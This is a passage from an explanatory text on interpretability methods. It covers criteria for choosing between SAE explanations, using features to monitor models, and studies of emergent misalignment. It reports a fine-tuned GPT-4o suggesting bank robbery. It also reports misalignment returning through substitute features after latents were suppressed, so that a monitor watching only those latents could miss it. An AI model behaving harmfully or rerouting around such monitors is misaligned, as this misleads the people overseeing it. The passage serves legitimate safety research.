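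This wording covers most of a checklist by Joshi and colleagues, in which researchers state what they measured, which alternatives they have not ruled out, what they varied, and where the claim applies. Adding "may" to a strong claim is not enough. In the annotation guide for their study of 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues treat "may encode" as the same kind of claim as "encodes", made with lower confidence. Writing "the circuit" can also overstate a result, because it suggests that there is only one.

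### Choosing between explanations that pass

More than one explanation may pass these tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and reached apparently valid but incompatible explanations. They propose to choose between such rivals by their *explanatory virtues*, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three of these the most important for the choice:

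- *Simplicity:* the explanation has few parts, a short description, or a short program that can generate it.
- *Fruitfulness:* it predicts data that were not available when the researchers formed it.
- *Being hard to vary:* no small change would improve the balance between its accuracy and its complexity.

They define the last of these with a score,

hv(E) = log P(x | E) − k(E)

where P(x | E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the data x, and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers the score. The table gives invented scores for three explanations of the email results.

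| What the explanation includes | log P(x \| E) | k(E) | hv(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | −40 | 10 | −50 |
| T and C | −12 | 15 | −27 |
| T, C and a latent with no effect | −12 | 20 | −32 |

Adding C makes the explanation more complex but greatly improves its predictions, whereas the extra latent only adds complexity, so it should be left out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that SAE explanations often contain such latents, which work like free parameters because they hardly affect the output.

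The scores depend on which data the explanation has to predict. If x contained only the model's preferred word on unedited formal emails, an explanation that included only C could predict it as well as one with both latents. The simpler explanation would get the better score, even though it omits a latent that contributes to the behaviour. When the explanations being compared contain dispensable features, x should therefore include logit differences, intermediate activations and the results of interventions.

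The choice of complexity measure also matters. Counting active latents, for example, can encourage feature splitting. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring description length instead avoided unwanted splitting, but they say that how to define simplicity in interpretability is still an open question.

They also value explanations that connect different observations, a virtue they call *co-explanation*:

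CoEx(E) = log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) ÷ (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

This is high when an explanation predicts the items in the data together better than it predicts each one separately. If M influences both "Sie" and "Ihr", an explanation that includes M predicts that the model will usually choose the formal version of both words or of neither. Separate explanations for the two words would not predict this connection.

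The method they consider most promising, *compact proofs*, uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. A better explanation should allow a higher bound or a shorter proof. But because the bound concerns only whether the answers are right, a proof might need only to limit how much harm a redundant feature could do, without explaining what the feature contributes. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

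### Monitoring a feature and removing it

An unnecessary feature may still be useful for predicting what a model will do. Munigety tested whether each of ten name latents could distinguish sentences where its name was the answer from sentences that did not contain the name. All ten did so perfectly, even on the reworded sentences, where removing the latents had less effect. This was an easy test, because a latent could pass by detecting the name anywhere in the sentence. But it shows that a feature's accuracy as a monitor can be independent of how much the behaviour depends on it.

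The difference matters in practice for *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

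To find features behind this change, they compared SAE latents before and after the training. Out of 2.1 million latents, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased the most on 44 test prompts, then steered the model with each one. Ten latents controlled the misalignment most strongly, and the one they labelled "toxic persona" had the largest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

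The toxic persona latent also separated misaligned models from aligned ones, partly because the researchers had selected for latents that became more active in misaligned models. More impressively, the latent sometimes indicated a problem before the models' sampled answers did. Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early warning.

The steering results seem to extend to other models, though they do not show that the latent is necessary. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates.

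Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested whether suppressing such features during training would prevent the misalignment. They chose latents in Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause and reverse it, then added a penalty to the training objective. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

λ · max(0, z − z(original))²

Here z is the latent's activity in the model during training, z(original) is its activity in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only when the latent rises above its original level. For latents that become less active with misalignment, a similar penalty applies when they drop below their original level.

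One setting reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of training data. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow training task fell by about 4%. But the misalignment returned when training continued for long enough, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence consistent with the model using other features or layers instead.

This result shows a limit of the eight tests above, which keep the model's weights fixed. A group that is necessary in the finished model may no longer be necessary if training can build a substitute. Blocking a feature could also make it less useful for monitoring, because the penalty keeps the selected latents near their original levels. A monitor that checked only those latents might not detect misalignment that had returned by another route.

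Researchers also have to check that the behaviour is what they think it is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately. It found that this was largely due to differences in the length of the training responses, because the rapid reversal largely disappeared when the lengths were similar. A feature that tracked response length could therefore have seemed to explain the recovery.

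### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers think interpretability should focus less on explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team describes moving away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now measures progress on *proxy tasks*, testable problems chosen because solving them should help with a larger goal, such as making advanced AI safe. It recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting the model or training a probe, and developing more complex ones only if these fail. On this view, if a latent is a reliable sign of misalignment, it matters less whether it also explains the misalignment.

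Some evidence favours starting with simple methods. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark that steers Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen language and scores its answers out of 100 for language and relevance. Directions calculated from average activations scored 84.5, and a similar method using SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, partly because SAEs were available for only a few layers, so the gap may not be due to the SAEs alone. Still, a researcher who only wanted to control the language would have had little reason to start with SAE features.

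Joshi and colleagues reply that a method's success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that also holds outside that task. They cite evidence that probes trained on SAE latents can fail when the kind of text changes. To trust a method elsewhere, researchers would need to rule out that it succeeded on the proxy task for reasons that do not apply in the new setting.

The blocking experiment supports both sides. The method worked well on the original test but failed with longer training, as we would expect from the reply. However, the researchers found the failure by training for longer and measuring the model's behaviour, which a pragmatic researcher could also have done. Knowing that other features might take over is a reason to run that test before relying on the method.
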